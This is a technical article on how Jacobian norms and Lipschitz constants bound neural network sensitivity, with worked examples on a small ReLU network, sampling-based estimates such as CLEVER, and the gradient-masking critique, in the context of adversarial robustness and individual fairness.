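# Jacobian-Based Bounds on Neural Network Sensitivity as Measures of Robustness and Fairness

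## How partial derivatives limit the change in a network's output

A Jacobian-based sensitivity bound is a number that limits how much a neural network's output can change when its input changes. The input is a list of features, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the income, age and debts of a loan applicant. The output is a list of scores. The partial derivative of a score with respect to a feature is the rate at which the score changes when only that feature changes. The Jacobian is the matrix of these partial derivatives, with one row for each score and one column for each feature. If the Jacobian stays small throughout a region of inputs, and the region has a suitable shape, the output cannot change much between any two inputs in it.

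Most of the interest in such numbers comes from concerns about adversarial robustness and individual fairness. Adversarial examples are inputs changed very slightly to make a network misclassify them, and in *ExLipBaB*, Splittgerber (2026) names robustness against them as a core application. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar outputs. One way to express this requirement is to limit how much the output may change per unit of dissimilarity.

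"Sensitivity" can refer to three quantities that support claims of different strength. The derivative at one input describes the network at that input and, approximately, very close to it. A sampled estimate is the largest Jacobian norm found at finitely many inputs, and the true maximum may be higher. A certified bound is proved to be at least as large as the true maximum over a stated region, so it is the only one of the three that supports a claim about untested inputs in that region.

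### The Jacobian of a small network

A network $f$ takes features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_m(x)$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of its Jacobian $J(x)$ is the partial derivative $\partial f_i / \partial x_j$ at the input $x$. If there is only one score, the Jacobian has a single row, the gradient. The image classifiers in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) have a Jacobian with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and this matrix is different for every image.

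For a small change $h$ in the input, $f(x+h) \approx f(x) + J(x)h$. Much applied work uses only this approximation. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), for example, uses it to estimate how a generative model's output probabilities change when its hidden state, the internal vector from which it computes them, shifts slightly. The approximation becomes exact as $h$ approaches zero, but it does not determine how small $h$ must be for the estimate to be accurate.

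A network that fits on one line makes the difference between "close by" and "everywhere" easy to see:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = |x_1| + 3\max(0,\, x_2 - 2).$$

This is a ReLU network, that is, a network whose units output the larger of zero and their input. It has three hidden units, $\max(0, x_1)$, $\max(0, -x_1)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - 2)$, and its output is the sum of the first two plus three times the third. At any input each unit is either on, and passes its input through unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. Hence the Jacobian of a ReLU network is a product of its weight matrices with diagonal matrices of ones and zeros slotted in between, as in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025):

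$$J(x) = W_L\, D_{L-1}(x)\, W_{L-1} \cdots D_1(x)\, W_1 .$$

Here $W_\ell$ holds the weights of layer $\ell$, and $D_\ell(x)$ has a one on the diagonal for each unit that is on at $x$. In the small network, $W_2 = (1, 1, 3)$ and $W_1$ has the rows $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. At the input $(1, 3)$ the first and third units are on, and the product is $(1, 3)$. The network's gradient can take only four values. It is $(1, 0)$ or $(-1, 0)$ where $x_2$ is below 2, because the third unit is off there, and $(1, 3)$ or $(-1, 3)$ where $x_2$ is above 2. In both cases the first entry has the same sign as $x_1$.

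### Measuring the size of a change and of a matrix

Comparing an input change with an output change requires a way to measure the size of each. The usual choice is the Euclidean norm, $\|v\|_2 = (\sum_i v_i^2)^{1/2}$. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes in all the features, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm takes the largest one. A faint haze over every pixel of a photograph is therefore tiny in $\ell_\infty$ but can be very large in $\ell_1$.

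Once vectors have lengths, a matrix has a natural size, which is the most it can stretch any vector:

$$\|A\| = \max_{v \neq 0} \frac{\|Av\|}{\|v\|}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \|Av\| \le \|A\|\,\|v\| \text{ for every } v.$$

If the input and output are both measured in Euclidean length, this is the spectral norm, $\|A\|_2$, the largest singular value of the matrix. If both are measured in $\ell_1$, it is the largest column sum of absolute entries, and if both are measured in $\ell_\infty$, it is the largest row sum of absolute entries. The derivation below uses no property of matrix norms other than the inequality on the right.

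Many papers report the Frobenius norm instead, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, because it is cheaper to compute. Its square is the sum of the squared singular values, while the square of the spectral norm is just the largest of them, and so

$$\|A\|_2 \le \|A\|_F \le \sqrt{r}\,\|A\|_2,$$

where $r$ is the rank of the matrix, which cannot exceed the number of rows or the number of columns. A limit that uses the Frobenius norm is therefore valid but may be loose. For a network with one score the two norms agree. For one with 1,000 classes the Frobenius norm can be almost 32 times the spectral norm.

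The Frobenius norm also measures the response to random noise, while the spectral norm measures the response to the worst direction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical study of networks with random weights, relies on the identity $\|J\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|Jr\|_2^2$, in which each entry of the vector $r$ is randomly plus or minus one. With the gradient $(1,3)$, the four possible sign vectors change the score by 4, 2, 2 and 4 in absolute value, and the mean of the squares is $10 = 1^2 + 3^2$. Each sign vector has squared length 2, so the average squared stretch (the squared change in the score divided by the squared length of the perturbation) is 5, compared with 10 in the direction $(1,3)$. The worst case is only twice the average in two dimensions, but for a single score in 150,528 dimensions it is 150,528 times the average, which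 is roughly why a test with random noise is poor evidence about an adversary.

For a single score there is one more norm to know. If $g$ is the gradient and $\|\cdot\|$ is the chosen length for input changes, the dual norm is

$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|v\| \le 1} g \cdot v ,$$

the largest change in the score, to first order, that a unit-length step can produce. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are each other's. Suppose that both features of the small network may shift by up to 0.1, which is a limit in $\ell_\infty$. Where the gradient is $(1,3)$ the worst shift raises both features by 0.1, and the score goes up by $0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4$. That is 0.1 times the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, which is 4. Someone who multiplied by the Euclidean norm, 3.16, would announce a limit that the network breaks.

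### From derivatives to a limit on change

The Lipschitz constant of $f$, after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$\|f(y) - f(x)\| \le L\,\|y - x\|$$

for all pairs of inputs $x$ and $y$. If the pairs range over every possible input the constant is global, and if they range over a stated region it is local to that region. Usage varies on this point. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, applies the phrase "local Lipschitz constant" to a single point, where it means the norm of the Jacobian at that point and so limits nothing at a distance. Splittgerber uses the same phrase for a region, as do Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*. Anyone reading a reported local constant has to find out which one it is.

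The link between the Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant takes a few lines of calculus. Assume for now that $f$ is smooth. Take two inputs $x$ and $y$ and walk from one to the other in a straight line, so that at time $t$, between 0 and 1, the position is $x + t(y - x)$. By the chain rule the output changes along the way at the rate $J(x + t(y-x))\,(y - x)$. Adding up the rate over the whole walk gives the total change:

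$$f(y) - f(x) = \int_0^1 J\big(x + t(y-x)\big)\,(y-x)\; dt .$$

The length of an integral is at most the integral of the lengths. At each moment, the length of $J(\cdot)(y-x)$ is at most $\|J(\cdot)\|\,\|y-x\|$, by the stretching inequality above. Replacing the norm at each moment by the largest norm on the line leaves

$$\|f(y) - f(x)\| \;\le\; \max_{0 \le t \le 1} \big\|J\big(x + t(y-x)\big)\big\| \;\cdot\; \|y - x\| .$$

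If the line between any two inputs in a region $\mathcal{X}$ stays inside $\mathcal{X}$, the output changes by at most the largest Jacobian norm in $\mathcal{X}$ times the distance between the inputs. (Strictly, the bound uses the supremum, the value that the norms approach if none of them reaches it.) The Lipschitz constant over $\mathcal{X}$ is therefore no larger than the largest Jacobian norm. It is also no smaller, because a short enough step from any point inside the region, in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most, changes the output by very nearly $\|J\|$ times the length of the step, so the two numbers are equal.

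Textbooks often use the mean value theorem instead of the integral. The theorem guarantees a point on the line where the derivative equals the average rate of change, but only for a single score. For example, the point $(\cos t, \sin t)$ has two coordinates and returns to its starting position after a full turn, so its average rate of change is zero even though its speed is always 1. The integral works for several scores because it doesn't require the derivative to equal the average at any one point.

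It also shows where slack comes from. Between $(1,1)$ and $(1,3)$ the small network's score rises from 1 to 4. The distance is 2 and the largest gradient norm along the way is 3.16, so the limit is 6.32, about twice the real change of 3. On half of the walk $x_2$ has no effect, and on the other half the step does not point in the steepest direction. On a walk from $(1,3)$ to $(2,6)$, $x_2$ always has an effect and the step points in the steepest direction, so the limit is exact. The score rises from 4 to 14, a change of 10 over a distance of $\sqrt{10}$. The global Lipschitz constant of this network is therefore $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16.

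### Why the region must be convex, and why one point is not enough

The derivation requires the straight line between $x$ and $y$ to stay inside the region where the Jacobian has been checked. A convex region guarantees this because it contains the line between any two of its points. Without convexity, the bound can fail. For example, the ramp $\max(0,x) - \max(0,x-1)$ is 0 for negative inputs, rises to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays there. Suppose the region consists of the inputs below 0 and the inputs above 1. The derivative is zero throughout this region, but the output differs by 1 between its two parts because the ramp rises in the gap between them. The Lipschitz constant over the region is 1, although the derivatives suggest 0.

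In their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) include the convexity condition in their version of the result. Jordan and Dimakis state theirs for any open set, which is too broad because the two-part region is open. Their proof integrates along the line from $x$ to $y$ and then takes the largest norm over the region, which is valid only when the line lies inside the region. This does not affect the constants they compute, because their algorithm searches polytopes (regions with flat sides), which are convex.

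Gaps between clusters are easy to overlook in data about people. Applicants may fall into two clusters, young people with small debts and older people with large debts. If an auditor checks the Jacobian only within each cluster, the result doesn't limit how much the output can differ between applicants in different clusters. To limit that difference, the auditor can check the Jacobian throughout the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains both clusters. The resulting limit may be larger, but it applies to any two applicants, including those in different clusters.

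The gradient at a single point is an even weaker basis for a bound. At $(1, 1.9)$, the small network's gradient is $(1, 0)$, with norm 1, so a first-order approximation predicts no change in the score for a move to $(1, 3)$. The score rises by 3 over that distance of 1.1. Measuring more precisely at $(1, 1.9)$ would not reveal this rise, because the third unit is off there and contributes exactly zero to every derivative. The gradient there would be the same if the factor in front of that unit were 3,000 instead of 3.

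### What happens at the kinks

The derivation assumed a smooth function, but ReLU networks are not smooth. The small network has kinks along the lines $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$, where its gradient does not exist. Every ReLU network with finite weights has a finite Lipschitz constant, since each of its layers does. By Rademacher's theorem, a function with a finite Lipschitz constant is differentiable almost everywhere, so the inputs where the gradient does not exist have zero volume.

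Even though the points where the Jacobian is undefined have zero volume, a straight line can run along a kink. Every point between $(0,0)$ and $(0,5)$ has $x_1 = 0$, so the Jacobian is undefined along that whole walk and can't be integrated. The rate of change *in the direction of the walk* still exists at almost every point, and Jordan and Dimakis prove a lemma showing that it never exceeds what the Jacobians at differentiable points of the region allow. In the example, the score stays constant up to $x_2 = 2$ and then rises at rate 3. The rates are the same on a parallel walk at $x_1 = 0.001$, where the gradient is $(1,0)$ and then $(1,3)$.

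To state the result for all points at once, Jordan and Dimakis use Frank Clarke's generalized Jacobian. At a given input, this is the set of all limits of Jacobians along sequences of differentiable points that converge to the input, together with all weighted averages of those limits. At a smooth point, it contains only the ordinary Jacobian. At $(0, 3)$, the neighbouring gradients are $(-1, 3)$ and $(1, 3)$, so the generalized Jacobian is the set of all vectors $(a, 3)$ with $a$ between $-1$ and $1$. At the corner $(0, 2)$, where four pieces meet, it is the set of all vectors $(a, b)$ with $a$ between $-1$ and $1$ and $b$ between $0$ and $3$. The Lipschitz constant over a convex region then equals the largest norm of any matrix in the generalized Jacobian at any point in the region. Luo and colleagues restate this theorem for convex *functions*, which would exclude most networks, but the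 proof by Jordan and Dimakis requires only the region to be convex.

The kinks can then be left out of the calculation. An average of matrices never has a larger norm than the largest among them, so the maximum always occurs at one of the original limits, and in a ReLU network each of these is the ordinary Jacobian of an adjoining linear piece. Splittgerber concludes that for all piecewise linear networks, the exact constant is the largest matrix norm among the linear pieces. For the small network, that means comparing the norms of four row vectors. For a real network, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units, which makes it impractical to list them all, so other methods are needed to compute a guaranteed bound.

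Software can still compute a wrong derivative at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis point out that the identity function, which has slope 1 everywhere, can be written as $2x - \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, sets the derivative of a ReLU unit at zero to zero, so it returns a slope of 2 at $x = 0$, which is not in the generalized Jacobian. Jordan and Dimakis prove that this cannot happen in networks "in general position", a condition on how the kinks of different units cross, and that almost every choice of weights satisfies this condition.

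The small network is one of the exceptions, since two of its units switch on the same line, $x_1 = 0$. The error there is in the opposite direction. At $(0, 1)$ automatic differentiation returns the gradient $(0,0)$, although the score rises at rate 1 whether $x_1$ goes up or down. The zero vector belongs to the generalized Jacobian at that point, but it is the smallest member, and a limit depends only on the largest. Trained weights will rarely make two units switch on the same line, but hand-built networks may. Features such as "number of missed payments" are also exactly zero for many people, so an auditor who evaluates gradients at real records should check that none of them is at a kink, or shift the inputs slightly.

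### Choices to make before measuring anything

Even with the mathematics settled, "the sensitivity of the network" can refer to several different numbers. All of the following are correct for the small network.

| What someone measures on the small network | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest gradient norm of the score, Euclidean distance, all inputs | 3.16 |
| The same, with input changes in $\ell_\infty$ | 4 |
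| The same, with input changes in $\ell_1$ | 3 |
| Euclidean again, with $x_2$ in months instead of years | 1.03 |
| Euclidean, for the probability instead of the score | 0.79 |
| Euclidean, for the score, where $x_2$ is below 2 | 1 |
| Mean gradient norm when 1% of people have $x_2$ above 2 | 1.02 |

The choice of output is the most misleading. Classifiers usually end by turning raw scores into probabilities, using the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ for a single score and the softmax for several. The derivative of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the resulting probability, so it is never more than $1/4$. Nair proved that the Lipschitz constant of the softmax is exactly $1/2$ in every $\ell_p$ norm, when the same norm is used for scores and probabilities. Much earlier work had assumed 1, and one paper had reported $1/4$. In the Euclidean norm, the softmax Jacobian comes closest to $1/2$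 when two classes each have nearly half the probability. In Nair's numerical example, two scores are 0 and eight are $-20$, and a tiny step from there can change the probabilities by 0.49999995 times its length. Luo and colleagues also found constants of $1/4$ for the sigmoid and $1/2$ for the softmax, and checked them numerically.

When two functions are composed, the Lipschitz constant of the result is at most the product of their constants. The Lipschitz constant for probabilities is thus at most a quarter or a half of the one for scores, even though the network itself is no steadier. For the small network followed by a sigmoid, the product is $3.16/4 = 0.79$, and the gradient norm approaches that value near the input $(0,2)$, just above the kink.

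Saturation is the more serious problem. At $(4,4)$ the score is 10 and the probability is 0.99995. The gradient of the score still has norm 3.16, but the gradient of the probability has norm 0.00014, so the output looks perfectly stable. If $x_2$ falls from 4 to 2, the derivative of the probability predicts a drop of 0.0003, but the actual drop is 0.018, more than sixty times as much. If an auditor differentiates a confident model's probabilities, the model will look insensitive at most of the inputs the auditor tries.

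Raw scores have the opposite weakness: their scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every score by ten makes the Lipschitz constant ten times as large but doesn't change the predicted class for any input. Scores can also all rise by the same amount, which changes neither the probabilities nor the predicted class. The natural output for questions about classification is therefore the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. Its gradient is the difference between two rows of the Jacobian, so the gradient's Euclidean norm is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the Jacobian's spectral norm. A Lipschitz constant for the margin is informative when compared with the size of the margin, and rescaling the scores multiplies both by the same factor.

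When people receive the probability itself, as a price or a risk rating, a fairness analysis should measure the probability and use the maximum of its derivative over the region, not the derivative at confident inputs. The final yes-or-no decision is never a usable output because it is a step function. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, and no finite Lipschitz constant holds across the step.

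A derivative is a rate *per unit*, so its size depends on the feature's units. If $x_2$ in the small network is a number of years and someone stores it in months, its derivative is divided by 12. The steep gradient $(1, 3)$ becomes $(1, 0.25)$ and the global constant falls from 3.16 to 1.03, though every person gets the same score as before. The guarantee is no stronger, because a distance of one along $x_2$ now means a month instead of a year. Standardizing a feature, which most data pipelines do by default, also rescales the derivative, multiplying it by the feature's standard deviation, so a constant reported without its units cannot be compared with any other.

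The choice of norm determines which changes count as equally large. Euclidean distance and $\ell_\infty$ are the common choices for pixels. With $d$ features, the Lipschitz constant for $\ell_\infty$ input changes can be up to $\sqrt{d}$ times the Euclidean one, which is a factor of 388 for the image classifiers of Khromov and Singh. The standard norms have few advantages for comparing people, since there is no obvious rate for trading a year of age against a thousand dollars of debt. Jordan and Dimakis mention that a Lipschitz bound could certify individual fairness if the input distance were a fair metric, meaning one that measures how similar two people are for the purpose of the decision. The source of such a metric is a question for the test of individual fairness.

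The safest region to choose is all inputs, but the resulting bound is often useless because it covers impossible cases, such as applicants with negative ages. Some architectures have no such bound. Luo and colleagues note that self-attention, the core operation of the transformer networks behind today's language models, has no finite global Lipschitz constant in its standard form. A constant for such a model exists only over a bounded region. One local bound that Luo and colleagues reproduce grows with the square of the input's norm and roughly with the square of the number of tokens.

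Khromov and Singh consider only the data and their neighbourhood, and call the largest Jacobian norm there the "effective" Lipschitz constant. This is sensible, but a neighbourhood of the data is rarely convex, so the constant limits the change in output between two inputs only when the line between them stays inside the neighbourhood. A ball around a single record is convex, and is usually the right region for studying small changes to that record.

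The final choice is between the mean and the maximum Jacobian norm. The mean over a data set takes little compute and is stable, and some researchers use it to measure a model's complexity. Khromov and Singh warn that it can be far below the largest value in the same sample and that it cannot by itself support claims about the Lipschitz constant. If one person in a hundred has $x_2$ above 2, the small network's mean gradient norm is 1.02, but the norm for that person is about three times as high. An adversary will look for such inputs, and in a fairness audit the members of a small group may fall in the rare steep region. The maximum does not average these inputs away, but a sample can miss them. In a random sample of 50 people, there is about a 60% chance that none has $x_2$ above 2, in which case the largest gradient norm in the sample is 1.

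## Estimating the bound from a finite sample

The most common way to estimate a Lipschitz constant is to compute the Jacobian at many inputs and keep the largest norm. This works for networks of almost any size, but the result can fall far below the constant, and the sample is not enough to determine by how much. People still use this method because the exact constant is hard to compute and they often have only data to describe the inputs that matter.

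*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no algorithm can compute it for every such network in polynomial time. With one hidden layer, the Jacobian is $W_2 D W_1$, and the constant is its largest norm over all patterns of ones and zeros on the diagonal of $D$ that some input produces. The problem is hard because there can be $2^k$ such patterns for $k$ hidden units. In their proof, Scaman and Virmaux choose the weights so that the squared norm becomes $\sum_i (h_i \cdot \sigma)^2$, where $\sigma$ lists the diagonal of $D$ and the $h_i$ are fixed vectors. Maximizing such a sum over a hypercube is a standard NP-hard problem.

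Approximating the constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis consider ReLU networks with $d$ inputs and one score, and measure input changes in $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$. They prove that for any $c > 0$, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of order $d^{1-c}$ of the true constant. The guaranteed factor must therefore grow almost in proportion to the number of inputs. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP about how long it takes to solve a standard logic problem. Both theorems concern the worst case, but exact algorithms finish on some small networks.

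Even a fast algorithm for computing the bound exactly would need a defined region of inputs to search. Nobody can write down the inequalities that separate photographs from other arrays of pixels, or plausible loan applicants from impossible ones, but a data set at least supplies examples of realistic inputs.

### Computing the norm at one input

Software computes the Jacobian by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in the network. One backward pass (backpropagation) returns one row of the matrix, which is the gradient of one score, and takes time proportional to the number of operations. A credit model with a single score needs one pass per applicant. The margin between two chosen classes also needs one pass per input. An image classifier with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 passes per image, and the full Jacobian for one image has 150,528 columns and fills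 about 600 megabytes. Khromov and Singh estimate that processing all 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, would take almost as much computation as training the network once. They used subsets of 200,000 and 50,000 images instead.

Power iteration finds the spectral norm without building the matrix. It starts from a random unit vector $v$ and repeats two steps:

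$$u = J v, \qquad v \leftarrow \frac{J^\top u}{\|J^\top u\|_2}.$$

Each round first computes the Jacobian-vector product $Jv$, the rate at which the scores change when the input moves along $v$, in one pass of forward-mode automatic differentiation. It then multiplies the result by $J^\top$ in one backward pass. Together, these steps multiply the part of $v$ along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. The direction with the largest singular value therefore comes to dominate, and $\|Jv\|_2$ approaches the spectral norm. Luo and colleagues give an error that shrinks like $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^T$ after $T$ rounds, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two largest singular values. Convergence is slow when these are close, but the estimate is then often good before $v$ reaches the right direction. For example, with singular values 3 and 2.9 and a start halfway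 between their directions, five rounds give 2.97. Stopping early can only underestimate the spectral norm, because $J$ stretches no unit vector by more than that.

Estimating the Frobenius norm takes even less computation. Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, compare ways to stabilize networks that simulate physical systems, and one of their training penalties averages $\|Jv\|_2^2$ over a few vectors $v$. If these are random sign vectors, the average is an unbiased estimate of the squared Frobenius norm. They call how to estimate Lipschitz constants efficiently during training an open research question. Penalties of this kind are a common substitute.

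### Choosing the inputs

The simplest sample is the data set itself. To study one record, an auditor can instead draw random points from a ball around it. A third option is to search by moving the input in directions that increase the Jacobian norm. Luo and colleagues did this with Adam, a standard optimizer, to check the constants of smooth activation functions. Scaman and Virmaux point out that this search fails for ReLU networks. The Jacobian is constant on each linear piece, so its norm has zero gradient almost everywhere and the input never moves.

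Scaman and Virmaux instead tried simulated annealing, which proposes random moves and sometimes accepts a worse one. On a ten-layer classifier of handwritten digits, it reached 107.8, while the largest norm in the data was 38.3. On four networks with only two inputs, its result was lower than the largest norm in the data three times and lower than the result of a grid search every time. No method is reliably best, and each gives a lower bound, so it is sensible to run several and report the largest result.

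One can also estimate the bound without derivatives by taking the largest ratio $\|f(x)-f(y)\| / \|x-y\|$ over pairs of data points, of which $n$ points form about $n^2/2$. Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, did this for models of law school admission, reoffending and credit risk, after dividing each feature by its standard deviation. Khromov and Singh found that pairs give lower estimates than Jacobians. This is because a ratio averages the slope along the line between two points. In the small network $f(x_1,x_2) = |x_1| + 3\max(0, x_2-2)$, the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,3)$ give a ratio of $3/2$, while the gradient at $(1,3)$ has norm 3.16.

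In an audit, however, comparing pairs of data points has the advantage of requiring only the model's outputs, so an outsider without access to the weights can do it. A pair with one point in each of two clusters also reveals a rise in the output between the clusters, which the Jacobians at the data points miss.

### Why the estimate can only be too low

The ratio of output change to input change between two points in the region is at most the Lipschitz constant $L$ by definition. The Jacobian norm at a point inside the region where $f$ is differentiable is also at most $L$, because a short enough step in the direction the Jacobian stretches most changes the output by nearly the norm times the step length. This holds at every sampled point, so the largest norm in the sample is at most $L$.

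The argument assumes that the software returns the norm of the true Jacobian, which it may not do at a kink. For example, if the identity function is written as $2x - \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at zero, so a sample that contains zero yields twice the true constant. Luo and colleagues write that PyTorch implementations often set the slope of a ReLU at zero to 1. PyTorch's standard ReLU uses 0, and with 1 the computed slope would be $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$, which is also wrong.

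The largest Frobenius norm in a sample may not be a lower bound, because the Frobenius norm can be larger than the spectral norm. Estimating it with random projections adds noise, and taking the maximum over many inputs tends to select estimates that are too high. These shortcuts can help find inputs where the spectral norm is likely to be large, and computing the spectral norm at those inputs gives a valid lower bound.

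### How easily a sample misses the steep region

Suppose $x_2$ in the small network follows a standard normal distribution in the population. The gradient norm is 3.16 for the 2.3% of people with $x_2$ above 2 and 1 for everyone else. The chance that 30 randomly drawn people all have a gradient norm of 1 is $0.977^{30}$, or about one half. For 100 people, it is about 10%.

In general, $n$ independent points all miss a region that holds a share $p$ of the population with probability

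$$(1-p)^n .$$

The sample size $n$ must be about $3/p$ to have a 95% chance of including at least one point from a region with probability $p$. This means about 3,000 points for a region that contains one person in a thousand, and about 3 million for a region that contains one in a million.

A sample that misses the steep region gives an estimate of exactly 1 instead of a value near 3.16, and the usual checks do not reveal the error. Resampling the same 30 people gives 1 every time, so the estimate appears to have no uncertainty. Doubling the sample may leave the estimate unchanged, which is easy to mistake for convergence. The probability of missing the region does not depend on how steep it is, and would be the same if the gradient norm there were 3,000.

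### CLEVER and extreme value theory

Extreme value theory uses the pattern of past maxima to estimate the limit beyond them, such as the highest flood a river can produce. In 1996 Wood and Zhang used it to estimate Lipschitz constants of functions with one input from the slopes between pairs of random points. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) adapted the method to classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, using gradient norms instead of slopes, and named it CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness).

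The method relies on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If the maximum of many independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. The reverse Weibull family has a finite right endpoint $a$:

$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right\} \quad \text{for } y < a, \qquad G(y) = 1 \quad \text{for } y \ge a .$$

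Gradient norms cannot exceed the local Lipschitz constant, so Weng and colleagues fit this family and take the endpoint $a$ as their estimate of the constant. The parameter $b$ sets the scale and $c$ sets the shape.

CLEVER takes an input $x_0$ with predicted class $c$, a rival class $j$, a norm $\ell_p$ and a radius $R$, and proceeds as follows.

1. Form the margin $g(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$ and choose the dual norm $\ell_q$, with $q = p/(p-1)$.
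2. Draw $N_s$ random points from the ball of radius $R$ around $x_0$.
3. Compute $\|\nabla g\|_q$ at each point by backpropagation and store only the largest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $N_b$ stored maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood and read off its endpoint $\hat a$.
6. Return the score $\min\big(g(x_0)/\hat a,\; R\big)$.

The score estimates a distance within which no change to the input can switch the prediction from class $c$ to class $j$. To compute a score against all rival classes, the algorithm runs once per rival and keeps the smallest result. If the sample misses a steep region, the estimate $\hat a$ is too low and the score is too high, so the network looks safer than it is.

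Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 points and $R = 5$, or 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class. They scored eleven networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. They compared the scores with the distances at which the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong search for adversarial examples, changed the prediction. A valid safe distance cannot exceed the distance of a successful attack. The averages below are Euclidean distances for randomly chosen rival classes. The last column uses Wood and Zhang's pairwise slopes instead of gradient norms.

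| Network | Successful attack | CLEVER | Pairwise slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.005 | 1.227 | 9.619 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 | 37.531 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.372 | 0.146 | 2.497 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | not computed |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | not computed |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | not computed |

The pairwise slopes are useless in high dimensions, while most CLEVER scores are plausible. But for the MNIST network with bounded ReLU units, which cap their output, the average CLEVER score exceeds the average attack distance, so some of the scores must be wrong. For Inception-v3, the score exceeded the attack distance on 23% of images with random rival classes and on 25% with the least likely class, though Weng and colleagues note that the gaps between score and distance were fairly small.

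For nearly all images, a standard goodness-of-fit test could not reject the reverse Weibull distribution at the 5% level. This is weak support for the estimated endpoint, because the test only checks whether the curve matches the sampled maxima, and the endpoint depends on gradients that the sample may have missed. ReLU networks also fit the theory poorly because their gradient norm takes only finitely many values. In the small network, every batch maximum is either 1 or 3.16, which a smooth distribution cannot describe. If the steep region filled only a billionth of the ball, 512,000 points would have a 0.05% chance of hitting it. All 500 batch maxima would then almost certainly equal 1, and a fit to them could not recover the 3.16.

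In high dimensions, uniform sampling also misses the region near the center of the ball. In a Euclidean ball of radius 5 with 150,528 dimensions, half of all uniformly drawn points lie within 0.00003 of the surface. The attacks on the ImageNet networks succeeded at distances of about 0.6 from the center, where such a sample has essentially no points.

Jordan and Dimakis computed exact constants for small networks, so they could measure the error directly. On a network that separates ones from sevens in MNIST, CLEVER's estimate was 37% below the true constant. A plain maximum over random points was 42% below and took about a sixtieth of the time. On a synthetic data set, CLEVER was 28% too high, while the plain maximum was 33% too low. CLEVER's extrapolation thus loses the plain maximum's one guarantee, that it never exceeds the true constant, and on MNIST it was only slightly more accurate.

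### Gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, made a more basic objection: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Gradient masking is any property of a network that makes its gradients useless for finding adversarial examples while the examples still exist. Goodfellow's illustration places a staircase in front of an ordinary, fragile classifier. It rounds each pixel value $x$ up to one of a fixed set of levels,

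$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil c\,x \rceil}{c},$$

with $c = 255$, for example. The rounding barely alters any image, so the classifier is about as easy to fool as before. But $h$ is flat almost everywhere, and the gradient of the whole network is zero at practically every random point. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and assigns it a very high score.

A staircase function has jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is not meant for such functions. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp of width $\delta$, which makes the constant finite. As $\delta$ shrinks, the chance that a sampled point lands on a ramp goes to zero. A single pixel on a ramp is enough to produce a nonzero gradient, so with 512,000 sampled images of 150,528 pixels each, the ramps would have to fill less than about one part in 77 billion of each step. In 32-bit arithmetic, ramps that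 narrow become jumps again for most pixel values.

Goodfellow addresses that case next. A computer rounds every number, so any function it evaluates is either constant or moves in jumps, and the theory behind CLEVER never strictly applies. This is usually harmless, but a sigmoid unit deep in its flat range can have a derivative so small that the computer rounds it to zero. As with the staircase, the user then receives a good score without any warning.

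Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, arguing that CLEVER is a tool for people who know how their network processes its input. Such people can keep the staircase in the forward pass but treat $h(x)$ as $x$ in the backward pass. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation, recovers the gradients of the classifier behind the staircase. Weng, Zhang and colleagues add that CLEVER avoids the flat range of the final softmax by differentiating raw scores, and that random points are likely to escape masking confined to the immediate surroundings of an image.

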